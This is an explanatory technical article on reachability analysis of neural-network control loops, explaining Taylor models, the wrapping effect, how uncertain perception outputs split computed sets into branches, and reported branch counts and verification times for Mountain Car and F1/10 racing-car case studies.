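# Branching and interval splitting in the reachability verification of neural control loops

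## What reachability analysis of a neural control loop computes

Reachability analysis is a technique from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically instead of sampling their behaviour. It computes a set containing every state that a system can reach from a given range of starting states. If that set contains no dangerous state, the system cannot reach one from those starting states. Control engineers first used the technique on conventional controllers. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to vehicles and robots steered by neural networks, whose outputs can change greatly when their inputs change slightly.

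Testing cannot give the same assurance, because a simulation follows one starting state at a time and the next run might fail however many have succeeded. The computation needed for a proof rises sharply when the system uses a camera or a laser scanner. An uncertain reading can leave the computed set on both sides of a decision, and the proof must then follow each outcome as a separate branch.

### The loop and the safety question

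A control loop is closed when the physical system, its sensors, its perception and its controller each feed the next at every time step. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write it as three equations:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = g(x(k)) + v(k)

u(k) = h(y(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, for instance a car's position and speed, and f is the known law of motion. The perception output y(k) is the true value g(x(k)) of the measured quantity, such as the car's distance from the lane centre, plus an error v(k). The controller h maps y(k) to a command u(k). Because v(k) covers all perception error, the verifier needs only a bound on it and no model of the camera.

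The earlier *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) takes a harder approach, keeping the whole image or laser scan inside the loop. Its sensor model produces a clean measurement, then passes it through a noise model whose strength δ can vary over a stated range.

Given an initial set X₀ and a safety property φ, the safety question in both versions is whether x(0) ∈ X₀ guarantees that φ holds for x(k) at every step k. Verifiers usually answer it for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

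### Pushing a set around the loop

A simulator sends a single point around the loop, and a verifier sends a set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *POLAR-Express*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, set out the procedure, which runs as follows in each control step:

1. From the current set of states, compute a set that contains every possible sensor reading, including the noise.
2. Push that set through the neural network layer by layer, which gives a set containing every command the controller might issue.
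3. Solve the equations of motion over one control period for all those states and commands together, and check the result against the unsafe states.
4. Take the set at the end of the period as the start of the next step.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Case Study* that reachability is undecidable for general hybrid automata (models that mix continuous motion with discrete switches), so no algorithm can settle every case. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation instead of the exact reachable set. The over-approximation has some convenient shape and contains every reachable state, usually along with some unreachable ones. If it is safe, the true reachable set is safe too, but an unsafe state in it may be unreachable and so does not prove the system unsafe.

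The surplus is hard to contain because each step starts from the inflated result of the last. For example, if a square with corners at (±1, ±1) is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result reaches ±1.41 on each axis. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it in a new upright box gives a bound of ±2, although the two rotations together map the original square onto itself. Specialists call this the wrapping effect.

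Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, showed how quickly accumulated error can ruin a proof, using a mechanical system with four state variables and a controller of 300 neurons. When they passed only the range of the network's outputs from step to step, the error exceeded tolerance after two control steps. The computation continued past 20 steps when they instead kept a polynomial linking the network's output to its input, together with an error interval.

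### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f over a domain D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder, such that for every x in D, f(x) equals p(x) plus some number in I. In reachability analysis, the variables of the polynomial usually stand for the initial state, so the set at step 50 still shows which initial states lead to which parts of it.

A one-dimensional example shows what that buys. Suppose x(0) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the system moves by x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the controller is a small network whose output is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. Write the start as 1 + 0.1s, with s running from −1 to 1. The command is then −0.5 − 0.05s, give or take 0.01, and the sum is

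x(1) = 0.5 + 0.05s + [−0.01, 0.01],

a set from 0.44 to 0.56. Plain interval arithmetic drops the link between state and command. It pairs any x(0) with any command between −0.56 and −0.44, and the result runs from 0.34 to 0.66, nearly three times as wide.

Over two further steps, the polynomial part shrinks from 0.05s to 0.025s and then 0.0125s because the controller is driving the state towards zero, but the remainder grows from ±0.01 to ±0.025 and then ±0.0475. The remainder grows because Taylor model addition adds the two remainders, so the error in the state cannot cancel against the same error in the command. In the true system, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.02. Multiplication is worse because large values amplify old errors. The new remainder is Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂, where Int(p) is the range of the polynomial p.

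Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, note that once remainders dominate, the method degenerates into interval arithmetic. The usual remedy is shrink wrapping, which replaces the Taylor model with a new one that contains the old set and has no remainder. At step 3 of the example the set is 0.125 ± 0.06, and shrink wrapping rewrites it as 0.125 + 0.06s′ with a fresh variable s′. The next step gives a spread of ±0.04 instead of ±0.0875. In several dimensions, the simplest form of shrink wrapping replaces the set with a box and discards the correlations between state variables, so it can lose more precision than it gains when there are many state variables.

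### Hybrid automata, Verisig and Flow*

Many controlled systems switch between modes with different dynamics. A driver-assistance system, for example, may have one mode for cruising and another for avoiding obstacles. A hybrid automaton models such a system as a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations, and transitions between them. A guard is a condition on the state under which a transition may happen, and a reset defines how the variables change when it does. Taylor models can also be used for hybrid automata. At each guard, the solver intersects the computed set with the guard condition and continues in the new mode.

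Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to turn the neural network itself into a hybrid automaton. Their tool, also called Verisig, relies on a property of the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a common activation function (the nonlinear step each neuron applies to its weighted input z). The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), a formula in the sigmoid's own value. Define g(t) = σ(tz). Then g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(z), and in between g obeys

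dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g).

Solving this equation for one unit of artificial time evaluates the neuron. With z = 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is σ(2). The same method works for the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, except that g starts at 0 and follows dg/dt = z(1 − g²).

Each hidden layer becomes one mode, in which all its neurons evolve in parallel until the artificial clock reaches 1, which is the guard condition. The reset then computes the weighted sums for the next layer and sets the clock back to zero. A network of L layers with N neurons each becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N main variables. The translation is exact, so it adds no error of its own.

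Verisig combines this automaton with the one for the physical system and passes the result to Flow*, an existing solver that builds Taylor models mode by mode. The method needs smooth activations, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. The guards inside the network depend only on the clock, so the entire set moves from layer to layer without being split. Only guards elsewhere in the loop, in the physical model, the sensor model or a yes-or-no perception decision, can split the set.

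### Mountain Car and the F1/10 car

Two systems recur in this line of work. Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must first back up the left slope to gather momentum for the right one. Its state is a position p and a velocity v. At each step the car moves by v, while the velocity itself changes by

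0.0015u − 0.0025cos(3p).

The first term is the push of the engine, with thrust u between −1 and 1, and the second is the pull of gravity along the slope. Position must stay within [−1.2, 0.6] and velocity within [−0.07, 0.07], and these limits make even this simple example a hybrid automaton.

In the version that Waite and colleagues verified, the controller receives the true velocity but has to estimate the position from a grey picture of 20 by 30 pixels. The simulator that draws the pictures is a black box, so they trained one network to generate the picture from the position and another to change its contrast or blur it. A third network estimates the position from the picture, and a fourth, with two layers of 16 neurons, chooses the thrust u. The analysis has to pass the set through all four networks at every step. The property to prove is that, from any starting position in [−0.59, −0.4],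 the car is at or beyond p = 0.45 by step 200 with a reward of at least 90. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1u², so the reward requirement limits how much thrust the car can use. The deadline matters for the proof because it replaces "the car eventually arrives" with a claim about a finite number of steps.

The F1/10 car is a real one-tenth-scale racing car. Its model has four state variables: two position coordinates, speed and heading. Throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of roughly 2.4 m/s. The controller sets only the steering angle, between −15 and 15 degrees, ten times a second. A LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each laser ray in a fan. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the version used here keeps 21, spread from −115 to 115 degrees around the car's heading.

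For a car in a hallway 1.5 m wide, Ivanov and colleagues compute the length of each ray by dividing the distance to a wall by the cosine of the ray's angle to the perpendicular. Near a corner, a ray can hit any of four walls, each with its own formula and guard. The computed length is also sensitive to the car's heading when the angle is large. With a wall 0.75 m away, a heading error of one degree changes a perpendicular reading by about a tenth of a millimetre, but it changes the reading at 80 degrees by almost half a metre.

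The 2019 study used Verisig to check whether the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway, takes a right-hand turn and never comes within 0.3 m of a wall in seven seconds. Waite and colleagues kept the strip and the seven seconds, but required the car to avoid crashing and to end well into the next hallway. They also added the fault that had caused real crashes, where a shiny surface deflects a ray and the sensor reports open space. In their model, a classifier network flags corrupted rays, which then read the maximum range, and a second network is meant to clean up the scan before the controller uses it. Geng and colleagues later verified variants of both systems, replacing the image and scan models with a bound on the perception error and using a non-neural controller in the car.

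### What a verdict means

"Verified" means that the computed set avoids every unsafe state over the whole horizon, which proves that the model is safe over that horizon. "Unsafe" requires a witness, normally one concrete trajectory that violates the property. The result is "not verified" if neither is established, because the computed set overlaps the unsafe states, the run hits a time limit, or the tool crashes. In the one-dimensional example above, suppose that x(3) ≥ 0.18 is unsafe. The computed set reaches 0.185, so the proof fails, even though the true system cannot exceed 0.155.

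When verification fails to reach an answer, the tool is often the reason. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a later version of Verisig ran for 3,331 seconds on a spacecraft docking problem without reaching an answer, while POLAR-Express proved the same property in under a minute. Tools that check networks differ as widely. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that on an adaptive cruise control benchmark, α-β-CROWN settled 50 cases, verifying 34 and falsifying 16, while NNV settled 19.

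A failed proof can help locate a real fault, though it does not itself show that the property is false. Ivanov and colleagues verified the original Mountain Car, without images, for every piece of the initial set except the leftmost, [−0.6, −0.59]. They then found a run from −0.6 that ended with a reward of 88, below the required 90, which disproved the property.

Failed proofs were much less informative for the F1/10 car. Of twelve controllers with 21 LiDAR rays, Verisig verified seven, did not finish on four and crashed on one. Ivanov and colleagues then drove all twelve in a real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered. The seven verified controllers completed 64 of 70 runs safely and the four unfinished ones 36 of 40, nearly the same rate. With the reflective surfaces uncovered, two of the unfinished controllers each completed eight of ten runs safely, while one verified controller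 completed none and another completed two. These results do not contradict the proofs, because the LiDAR model used in them did not include reflections. Ivanov and colleagues still suggest that difficulty in verifying a controller may be a warning sign, since some of the hard-to-verify controllers took very different paths from nearly identical starts.

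## How an uncertain perception output creates branches

Nearly identical starting states can lead to very different paths when a component of the loop makes a discrete choice, such as whether a laser ray counts as corrupted or whether the car steers left or right. A small change in the input reverses that choice only at the decision boundary, so the verifier has difficulty when the set it computes lies across that boundary.

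### The branching condition

Let c be a component with finitely many possible outputs, such as a yes-or-no classifier. Let X be the current set of states and V the range of the noise, so that c receives the input g(x) + v for some x in X and some v in V. For each output q, define

X_q = {x in X : c(g(x) + v) = q for at least one v in V}.

If only one X_q is non-empty, the verifier continues with that set. If two or more are non-empty, the loop branches, and the verifier must continue from each one separately, with the component's output fixed at the corresponding q. Omitting any of them would leave a gap in the proof, because a run of the system might pass through the omitted states.

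A single possible reading is enough to create a branch, however unlikely that reading is. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into the semantics of its framework, also called Verse, for verifying scenarios with several cars or drones. A noisy sensor in Verse returns every observation that the noise could produce, and a mode change is possible if any of those observations satisfies its guard. Suppose a car changes lane when it measures a gap of less than 10 m to the vehicle ahead, with a measurement error of up to 1 m. At a true gap of 10.5 m, the reading could be anything from 9.5 to 11.5 m, so the car might change lane or keep cruising, and the verifier must check both continuations. Verse also checks the lane change against a map of the road and creates no branch if there is no lane to move into.

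Verifiers also split sets by choice, to get tighter bounds. This is usually called branch-and-bound, and it can be confused with the branching that discrete outcomes cause. The CLIPPER verifier in *Closing the Loop* (2026) can split the set at a chosen step into cells, compute new bounds for each cell over the rest of the horizon and check each one against the specification. As with branches, the check succeeds only if every cell passes. But CLIPPER could also leave the set whole and accept looser bounds, because all the cells obey the same equations. With a discrete outcome, the equations differ on the two sides of the boundary.

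### Two steps of a small loop

The following loop has one state variable, and its controller uses only the sign of a noisy measurement:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k)

u(k) = −sign(x(k) + v(k))

The noise v(k) can take any value between −0.02 and 0.02 at each step. We define sign(0) as +1. Each command moves x by 0.1, towards zero if the measurement has the same sign as x. The initial set is [0.05, 0.15].

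At step 0, the smallest possible measurement is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the command is −1 for every starting state and noise value. The whole set therefore moves down to x(1) in [−0.05, 0.05] without branching.

At step 1, the measurement can be anything from −0.07 to 0.07, so both signs are possible:

| x(1) | Possible commands | x(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | −1 | −0.08 to −0.05 |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | −1 or +1 | −0.12 to −0.08, or 0.08 to 0.12 |
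| −0.05 to −0.02 | +1 | 0.05 to 0.08 |

Grouping the results by command gives two branches. With u = −1, x(2) lies in [−0.12, −0.05], and with u = +1, it lies in [0.05, 0.12).

When x(1) is 0.04 or −0.04, the state alone determines the command, so a verifier that started from a small enough piece of the initial set would compute only one outcome. When x(1) is 0.01, the command depends on the noise. Even the single starting state 0.11 then has two possible trajectories, and splitting the initial set cannot remove either of them.

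To get exactly these two sets, the tool has to cut x(1) at the guard. Le and colleagues mention a technique for doing this with Taylor models, called domain contraction. The starting state can be written as x(0) = 0.1 + 0.05s, with s between −1 and 1, so that x(1) = 0.05s. The command −1 is possible only if x(1) ≥ −0.02, which means s ≥ −0.4, so the solver continues this branch with s confined to [−0.4, 1]. Because s represents the starting state, the smaller domain also gives the starting states that can enter the branch, from 0.08 to 0.15. Starting states from 0.05 to 0.12 can enter the other branch.

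A tool that follows both branches without cutting the interval starts each from the full [−0.05, 0.05] and arrives at [−0.15, −0.05] and [0.05, 0.15]. Both sets still contain every reachable state of their branch, but each is 0.10 wide instead of 0.07. The values from −0.15 to −0.12 come from states such as x(1) = −0.05, which the tool pushes further down although the controller would always push them up. If the unsafe states were those with x ≤ −0.13, the proof would fail even though the loop has no fault.

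### Sources of discrete outcomes

In the racing-car model of Waite and colleagues, the classifier that flags corrupted rays is a neural network c_n with one yes-or-no output per ray. Write g_c(x) for the clean scan that the hallway geometry predicts at state x, and let the superscript d pick out one ray. The rest of the loop then receives the reading

g_n(x, g_c(x))^d = g_c(x)^d, if c_n(x, g_c(x))^d = 0

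g_n(x, g_c(x))^d = y_a, if c_n(x, g_c(x))^d = 1

where y_a is the sensor's maximum range, 5 m on this car. To train the classifier, Waite and colleagues compared the scans from 115 real runs with the predicted clean ones and labelled a ray as corrupted wherever the two differed by more than a threshold.

The classifier is deterministic, so at any exact state it either flags a ray or does not. A branch opens only when the computed set contains states of both kinds. Suppose the predicted distance along a ray is between 1.2 and 1.3 m, and the classifier flags that ray in part of the set. One branch continues with a reading of 1.2 to 1.3 m and the other with exactly 5 m. Even one corrupted ray can change the steering command significantly. The denoising network later in the loop may bring the two scans close together again, but by then the verifier already has two sets to track.

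The clean scan can branch as well, because the formula for a ray depends on the wall it hits. In their 2019 study, Ivanov and colleagues use four cases for a car inside a right-hand corner. Let θ be the car's heading and α the angle of the ray relative to it, with angles to the right negative. Let θ_r and θ_l be the directions of the right and left corners, and d_right, d_back, d_front and d_left the distances to the walls:

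| Direction of the ray | Wall | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| θ + α ≤ θ_r | right | d_right / cos(90° + θ + α) |
| θ_r < θ + α ≤ −90° | back | d_back / cos(180° + θ + α) |
| −90° < θ + α ≤ θ_l | front | d_front / cos(θ + α) |
| θ_l < θ + α | left | d_left / cos(90° − θ − α) |

If the car's position or heading is uncertain enough for the ray to fall on either side of a corner, the verifier has to follow both cases. The difference between the two readings depends on the corner. Suppose the car is in the middle of a hallway 1.5 m wide, facing straight ahead, 1 m short of the inner corner of a right turn into another hallway of the same width. A ray that just hits the right-hand wall measures 1.25 m, while one that just misses it reaches the far wall and measures 3.125 m. At the outer corner, where the front and left walls meet, the formulas for the two walls both give 2.61 m, so the reading does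 not jump. Both corners can still produce branches, because the hybrid automaton has a separate mode for each wall.

Another source is a component that chooses among controllers. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divided racing tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car does not know the track in advance, so a mode predictor has to work out the current segment from the LiDAR scan. Each kind of segment has an exit detector, a small network that judges whether the car has left it. With q(k) for the predicted mode and o(k) for the scan at step k, the rule is

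q(k) = q(k−1), if the exit detector for q(k−1) outputs 0

q(k) = μ(o(k)), if it outputs 1

where μ is another network, which picks the new mode. In the automaton that the verifier receives, every possible output is a separate mode.

The prediction can be wrong because the sensor's range is only 5 m, so a sharp turn beyond that distance looks like a straight hallway. In simulations, the predictor sometimes chose the wrong mode far from a turn and corrected itself later. Ivanov and colleagues therefore had to prove that the car stays safe even while the wrong controller is steering. Mistaking a straight segment for a 90-degree right turn does not change the steering, since the 90-degree controller also drives the straight segments. The verifier still has to follow two cases, because a different exit detector runs at the next step.

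Branches can also come from the way the proof describes perception error. A camera or laser scanner is often less accurate in some places than in others, and Geng and colleagues accordingly use a separate error bound η_i for each region S_i of the state space. The measurement equation becomes

y(k) = g(x(k)) + [−η_i, η_i], if x(k) is in S_i.

Each region now acts as a guard. A set that lies across the boundary between two regions needs one continuation for each error bound, even though nothing physical happens to the car when it crosses. Error bounds that vary with time instead of by region do not cause this branching, because the same bound applies to the whole set at any given step.

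The racing car in the same study has a bang-bang controller, which always applies the maximum command in one direction or the other. It estimates how far the car is from a reference path in heading, e_θ, and in distance, e_d, and sets the steering angle to

δ = 15° · sign(e_θ + e_d).

The verifier has to branch whenever the possible values of the sum include zero. This happens often because a working controller keeps driving the sum towards zero, which brings the set back to the decision boundary, as in the small loop above. Geng and colleagues found that this controller caused the vast majority of the branching in the racing car. In their version of Mountain Car, which has a smooth neural controller, the branches came from the boundaries between regions.

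### Why blur widens the set and a reflection splits it

Waite and colleagues call noise of any size benign if it changes slowly from one state to the next and adversarial if it can change abruptly. A change in lighting may alter every pixel of an image considerably and still be benign, because its effect is much the same wherever the car is.

Blur does not create branches. To blur a Mountain Car picture, Waite and colleagues added two fainter copies of it, shifted left and right by a distance δ that could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. As δ varies over this range, the brightness of each pixel varies over an interval without gaps. The position estimator turns these intervals into an interval of positions, which the controller turns into an interval of thrusts. Blur makes all of these intervals wider but does not split any of them.

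*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) follows the same pattern with a learned substitute for the camera. At each step, its forward analysis bounds the observations the substitute can produce, the actions the controller can take in response, and the next states. Uncertainty in the image widens the bounds on the actions and next states, which carry it into the next step.

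Enough widening can still cause a branch later, because part of a very wide set may reach one of Mountain Car's limits on position or speed while the rest does not. This was uncommon in practice. Waite and colleagues report an average of fewer than 1.4 branches per instance for Mountain Car, compared with almost seven for the racing car.

A reflected ray, by contrast, might read 1.25 m from one position and 5 m from a position right beside it, with no readings in between. Waite and colleagues advise against training a single continuous network to reproduce both readings, because a continuous function that takes the values 1.25 and 5 must also take every value between them. The verifier would then have to prove the car safe for readings, such as 2 or 3 m, that the sensor never gives at that spot. The classifier avoids those false readings but splits the set.

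The small loop has the same trade-off. Its branches at step 2 are [−0.12, −0.05] and [0.05, 0.12). A single interval around both would leave the verifier with one fewer branch, but it would also contain x = 0, which the loop cannot reach at that step. If there were an obstacle at x = 0, the verifier could prove from the two separate sets, but not from the single interval, that the loop avoids it at step 2.

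The noise in that loop varies continuously and never exceeds 0.02, but the loop still branches because the controller outputs either −1 or +1, and a tiny uncertainty about x can leave both commands possible. In the racing car with the corrupted-ray classifier, the controller is a smooth network and the jumps are in the scan. Branching requires only that some step between the state and the command has a discrete outcome, and that the reachable set reaches the boundary between outcomes.

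### Real and spurious branches

A branch is real if at least one run of the modelled system produces its sequence of outcomes, and spurious if only the surplus states in an over-approximation produce it. Both branches of the small loop are real. A spurious branch can arise when the same loop starts from [0.13, 0.17]. Then x(1) lies in [0.03, 0.07], every measurement is positive and the command at step 1 is always −1. If accumulated error had inflated the computed set for x(1) to [0.01, 0.09], the smallest possible measurement would be −0.01, and the verifier would have to open a branch for u = +1. That branch would put x(2) between 0.11 and 0.12, whereas x(2) lies between −0.07 and −0.03 in every real run.

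Spurious branches also appear when a tool does not preserve the dependence between two uncertain quantities. The rays of a full LiDAR scan are 0.25 degrees apart. Suppose the car's heading is uncertain, so that one ray points anywhere from 0.3 degrees right of a corner to 0.2 degrees left of it. The next ray to the left then points anywhere from 0.05 degrees right of the corner to 0.45 degrees left. Considered separately, each ray could pass on either side, which gives four combinations. Only three can occur, because the second ray must pass to the left of the corner whenever the first does. A tool that cuts the range of headings at the first ray's guard can discard the fourth combination, because no heading fits it. Without the cut, the tool has to follow all four.

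Following a spurious branch takes time, and if the branch reaches an unsafe state, it also blocks the proof. But the verifier cannot discard a branch just because no simulation has entered it, since the few starting states that lead there may not have been simulated.

No general procedure can tell the two kinds apart. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is also undecidable for loops with a neural controller, even when the physical system is trivial. Whether any run reaches a particular guard is a reachability question. The result applies to runs of unlimited length, so exact answers may still be possible for some simple systems over a fixed horizon. In general, a verifier can compute a tighter set and check whether it still crosses the boundary.

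The model can also allow a branch that never occurs in the physical system. If the noise bound in the small loop were 0.06 instead of 0.02, the starting state 0.05 could produce a measurement of −0.01, and the loop would branch at step 0. If the actual sensor never errs by more than 0.02, that branch exists only because the bound is too loose. Removing it requires a tighter error bound, because even an exact set computation would include every branch the model allows.

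At least some of the branches in the racing-car studies are real, since the mode predictor predicted wrong modes in simulation. The proportion is unknown because the branch counts do not separate real branches from spurious ones.

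## Why branches multiply and must each be verified

A verifier that cannot distinguish real branches from spurious ones must verify all of them. The number of branches can grow quickly because each one may split again at the next control step.

### Every branch has to be safe

A safety proof requires that the reachable set never intersects the unsafe set U, as the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) puts it. Once the loop has branched, the computed set at step k is the union of the sets in all the branches. If R_b(k) is the set in branch b, the verifier must therefore show that

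R_b(k) ∩ U = ∅ for every branch b and every step k.

Suppose an instance has 70 branches, of which 69 finish safely and one runs out of time. The instance is still unproved, because the system might follow the unfinished branch.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) proves by induction that a procedure of this kind misses no reachable state. If the sets at step j together contain every state the system can be in, and the verifier computes a successor for every command possible from each set, then the sets at step j+1 also contain every possible state. If the verifier leaves out even one successor, the induction fails from that step on.

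Disproving safety takes only one concrete run, whichever branch it belongs to, and the verifier can then abandon the rest.

A verifier that finishes only some of the branches still proves safety for the starting states that lead only to those branches. In the small loop with the noisy sign measurement, starting states between 0.08 and 0.12 can enter either branch. If the verifier finishes only the u = −1 branch, it has proved safety for starting states from 0.12 to 0.15, but not for those between 0.08 and 0.12.

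A proof must cover even the improbable branches. Geng and colleagues accept a 5% chance that the perception error exceeds their bounds at some point in a run, but within those bounds their analysis is worst-case, so it has to account for every branch.

### Why branches cannot share a computation

Two branches have the same history up to the step where they split, and the verifier computes that part once. After the split, the equations of motion contain a different command in each branch.

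The racing car with the bang-bang controller, which always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, shows how fast the branches separate. At a speed of 2.4 m/s and with 0.45 m between the axles, its heading changes at

(2.4 / 0.45) · tan 15° ≈ 1.43 radians per second,

or about 8 degrees in a control step of 0.1 seconds. After one step, the headings in the two branches differ by about 16 degrees. Neighbouring rays in the 21-ray scan are only 11.5 degrees apart, so a given ray may now hit different walls in the two branches. The next scan is different, and so are the decisions that depend on it.

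Clavière and colleagues studied ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller for drones in which even the neural network can differ from branch to branch. Once a second, the controller chooses one of five commands: no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. It has a separate network for each previous command, so a branch where the last command was a left turn uses a different network from one where it was a right turn.

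Their verifier therefore stores each branch as a pair of one box of physical states and one command. In every control period, it computes a new box for the end of the period and then determines which commands could come next. The network scores each command, and the command with the lowest score is selected. When the input is a box, each score becomes an interval. If the score for a weak left turn lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the score for a strong left turn between 0.3 and 0.5, and all others above 0.6, either left turn could have the lowest score. The verifier then creates two pairs, each of which needs its own computation in the next period.

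The earlier a split happens, the more computation it adds. In a run of 50 steps, a split at step 5 duplicates 45 steps of work, compared with five for a split at step 45.

### Growth in the worst case

After its first split, the small loop has one branch in [−0.12, −0.05] and another in [0.05, 0.12). All measurements are negative in one and positive in the other, so neither splits at step 2. The commands then bring both back towards zero, to [−0.02, 0.05] and [−0.05, 0.02). Each of these sets contains states from which either command is possible, so both branches split at step 3. The pattern repeats from there:

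| State | Branches |
|---|---|
| x(1) | 1 |
| x(2) | 2 |
| x(4) | 4 |
| x(10) | 32 |
| x(20) | 1,024 |
| x(50) | 33,554,432 |

The number of branches doubles every two steps and reaches 2^25, or about 33.6 million, after 50 steps. Even at one second per branch, a single processor would need more than a year to check them all.

All 33.5 million branch sequences can occur, even from the single starting state 0.11. From there, the loop moves to 0.01 and returns to it every second step, and each time the noise can send it either way. Tighter bounds or a smaller initial set would not remove any of these sequences.

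The reachable set, meanwhile, does not grow. At every even step from step 2 on, the state lies in [−0.12, −0.05] or [0.05, 0.12). The 33.5 million branches repeatedly cover these two short intervals, so merging branches can save a lot of work.

The number of branches can grow even faster when a loop makes several decisions per step. If a step contains m yes-or-no decisions, each branch has up to 2^m successors, and T steps produce up to 2^(mT) branches. A classifier that flags each of 21 LiDAR rays as clean or corrupted has 2^21 possible outputs, about 2.1 million, in a single step. For ACAS Xu, five possible commands at each of 20 steps allow up to 5^20 command sequences, about 95 trillion.

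### Why real counts are much lower

Waite and colleagues used such a 21-ray classifier in their racing car, and their instances averaged 6.88 branches over the whole run. Most of the 2.1 million combinations never arise because most rays are far from a decision boundary.

In a 2021 compositional study of a racing car, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting area into squares of 5 by 5 mm, with the car's heading at the start of a track segment uncertain by about 0.4 degrees. Within one square, the direction of a corner 1 m away, relative to the car's heading, varies by less than one degree. Because the rays are 11.5 degrees apart, the car's exact position and heading can change which side of the corner a ray passes on for at most one ray, and the rest always pass on the same side.

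Decisions about neighbouring rays are also linked, as in the earlier example of two rays near a corner. A tool that tracks this link needs to consider only n + 1 combinations for n doubtful rays at one corner, instead of 2^n. For four rays, that is five combinations instead of 16.

Some branches also end early, because Clavière and colleagues stop following a branch once all its states are in a target set. For ACAS Xu, this means the other aircraft has left the sensors' 8,000-foot range.

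These effects slow the growth but don't necessarily stop it. Geng and colleagues report that the number of branches for their racing car had not passed 50 when the car came closest to the wall, just after the corner and a little more than halfway through a 50-step run. By comparison, the small loop already has 8,192 branches after 26 steps. But the racing car's count continued to grow exponentially after the corner.

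### How wider sets lead to more branches

A simple model shows how much the width of the sets matters. Suppose that decision boundaries are 10 cm apart, and that a set 1 cm wide lands at a random position among them at each step. It then lies across a boundary in one step out of ten, and the expected number of branches grows by 10% per step:

| Width of the set | Chance of a split per step | Expected branches after 50 steps |
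|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 5% | 11 |
| 1 cm | 10% | 117 |
| 2 cm | 20% | 9,100 |

Doubling the width from 1 to 2 cm multiplies the expected number of branches by almost 80.

The model keeps the width of the set fixed, but in a real loop a wider set leads to a wider range of commands, which can widen the set further. In the racing car, one degree of uncertainty in the steering angle adds about half a degree of uncertainty in the heading within one control step, which is more than the heading uncertainty at the start of a segment in the 2021 study. More rays in the next scan are then uncertain, and the set is more likely to branch.

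Large steering movements make this worse. Ivanov and colleagues explain that the neural controller is sensitive to small input changes when it has to take drastic action, and this sensitivity amplifies the approximation error the verifier has already accumulated.

Adding boundaries between regions can increase verification time even when it narrows the reachable sets. In the Mountain Car experiments of Geng and colleagues, increasing the number of regions with separate error bounds from three to seven reduced the total width of the reachable sets by about 28%, because the bounds fitted the actual errors more closely. But verification time rose from about 100 hours to 256, because the extra boundaries produced more branches.

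### Branch counts and running times for the racing car

In their 2019 study of a single right-hand turn, Ivanov and colleagues counted the paths that arise when a ray could reach different walls. With 21 rays, controllers averaged 1.15 to 2.83 paths per instance. The number of paths could affect verification time more than the size of the network did. Among controllers trained with the same algorithm, those with 64 neurons per layer averaged 2.2 to 2.83 paths and took 4,731 to 8,641 seconds per instance. The larger networks, with 128 neurons per layer, averaged 1.6 to 1.78 paths and took 3,760 to 5,954 seconds.

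The 2021 study reports much higher counts and gives more detail. It verified each kind of track segment separately, with 1,000 instances for each of four turns. The loop now included the mode predictor, which does not treat left and right turns symmetrically, so they needed separate proofs.

The table below gives averages per instance. Hours per branch is the average time divided by the average number of branches. The last two columns come from an easier version of the problem, with no uncertainty about the car's starting position along the track.

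| Turn | Branches | Hours | Hours per branch (derived) | Branches, easier version | Hours, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 8.22 | 5.80 | 0.71 | 2.30 | 2.18 |
| 90 degrees left | 6.77 | 7.08 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 2.38 |
| 120 degrees right | 12.17 | 12.22 | 1.00 | 3.45 | 2.97 |
| 120 degrees left | 14.62 | 11.41 | 0.78 | 2.15 | 2.87 |

On the full problem, a branch took between about 0.7 and 1.05 hours. Some instances were far above the average, with more than 70 branches and over 60 hours of computation. The machine had 80 cores, but Ivanov and colleagues noted in 2019 that Flow*, the solver behind Verisig, does not divide one instance among several cores. A 60-hour instance therefore occupies one core for two and a half days, and the proof for that turn is incomplete until it finishes.

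Averaged over left and right, the 120-degree turns had about 1.8 times as many branches as the 90-degree turns and took about 1.8 times as long to verify. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the larger open space in a 120-degree turn, where more rays can reach different walls, and to the sharper steering the turn requires.

However, branch counts do not explain all the differences in verification time. The 90-degree left turn had fewer branches than the right turn but took longer to verify, while the 120-degree left turn had more branches but took less time. The timing of the splits might explain this, since early splits duplicate more work, but the study reports only averages.

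Straight segments needed far less work. The first stretch of a straight, where the car steers little, averaged 1.35 branches and 0.93 hours over 20 instances.

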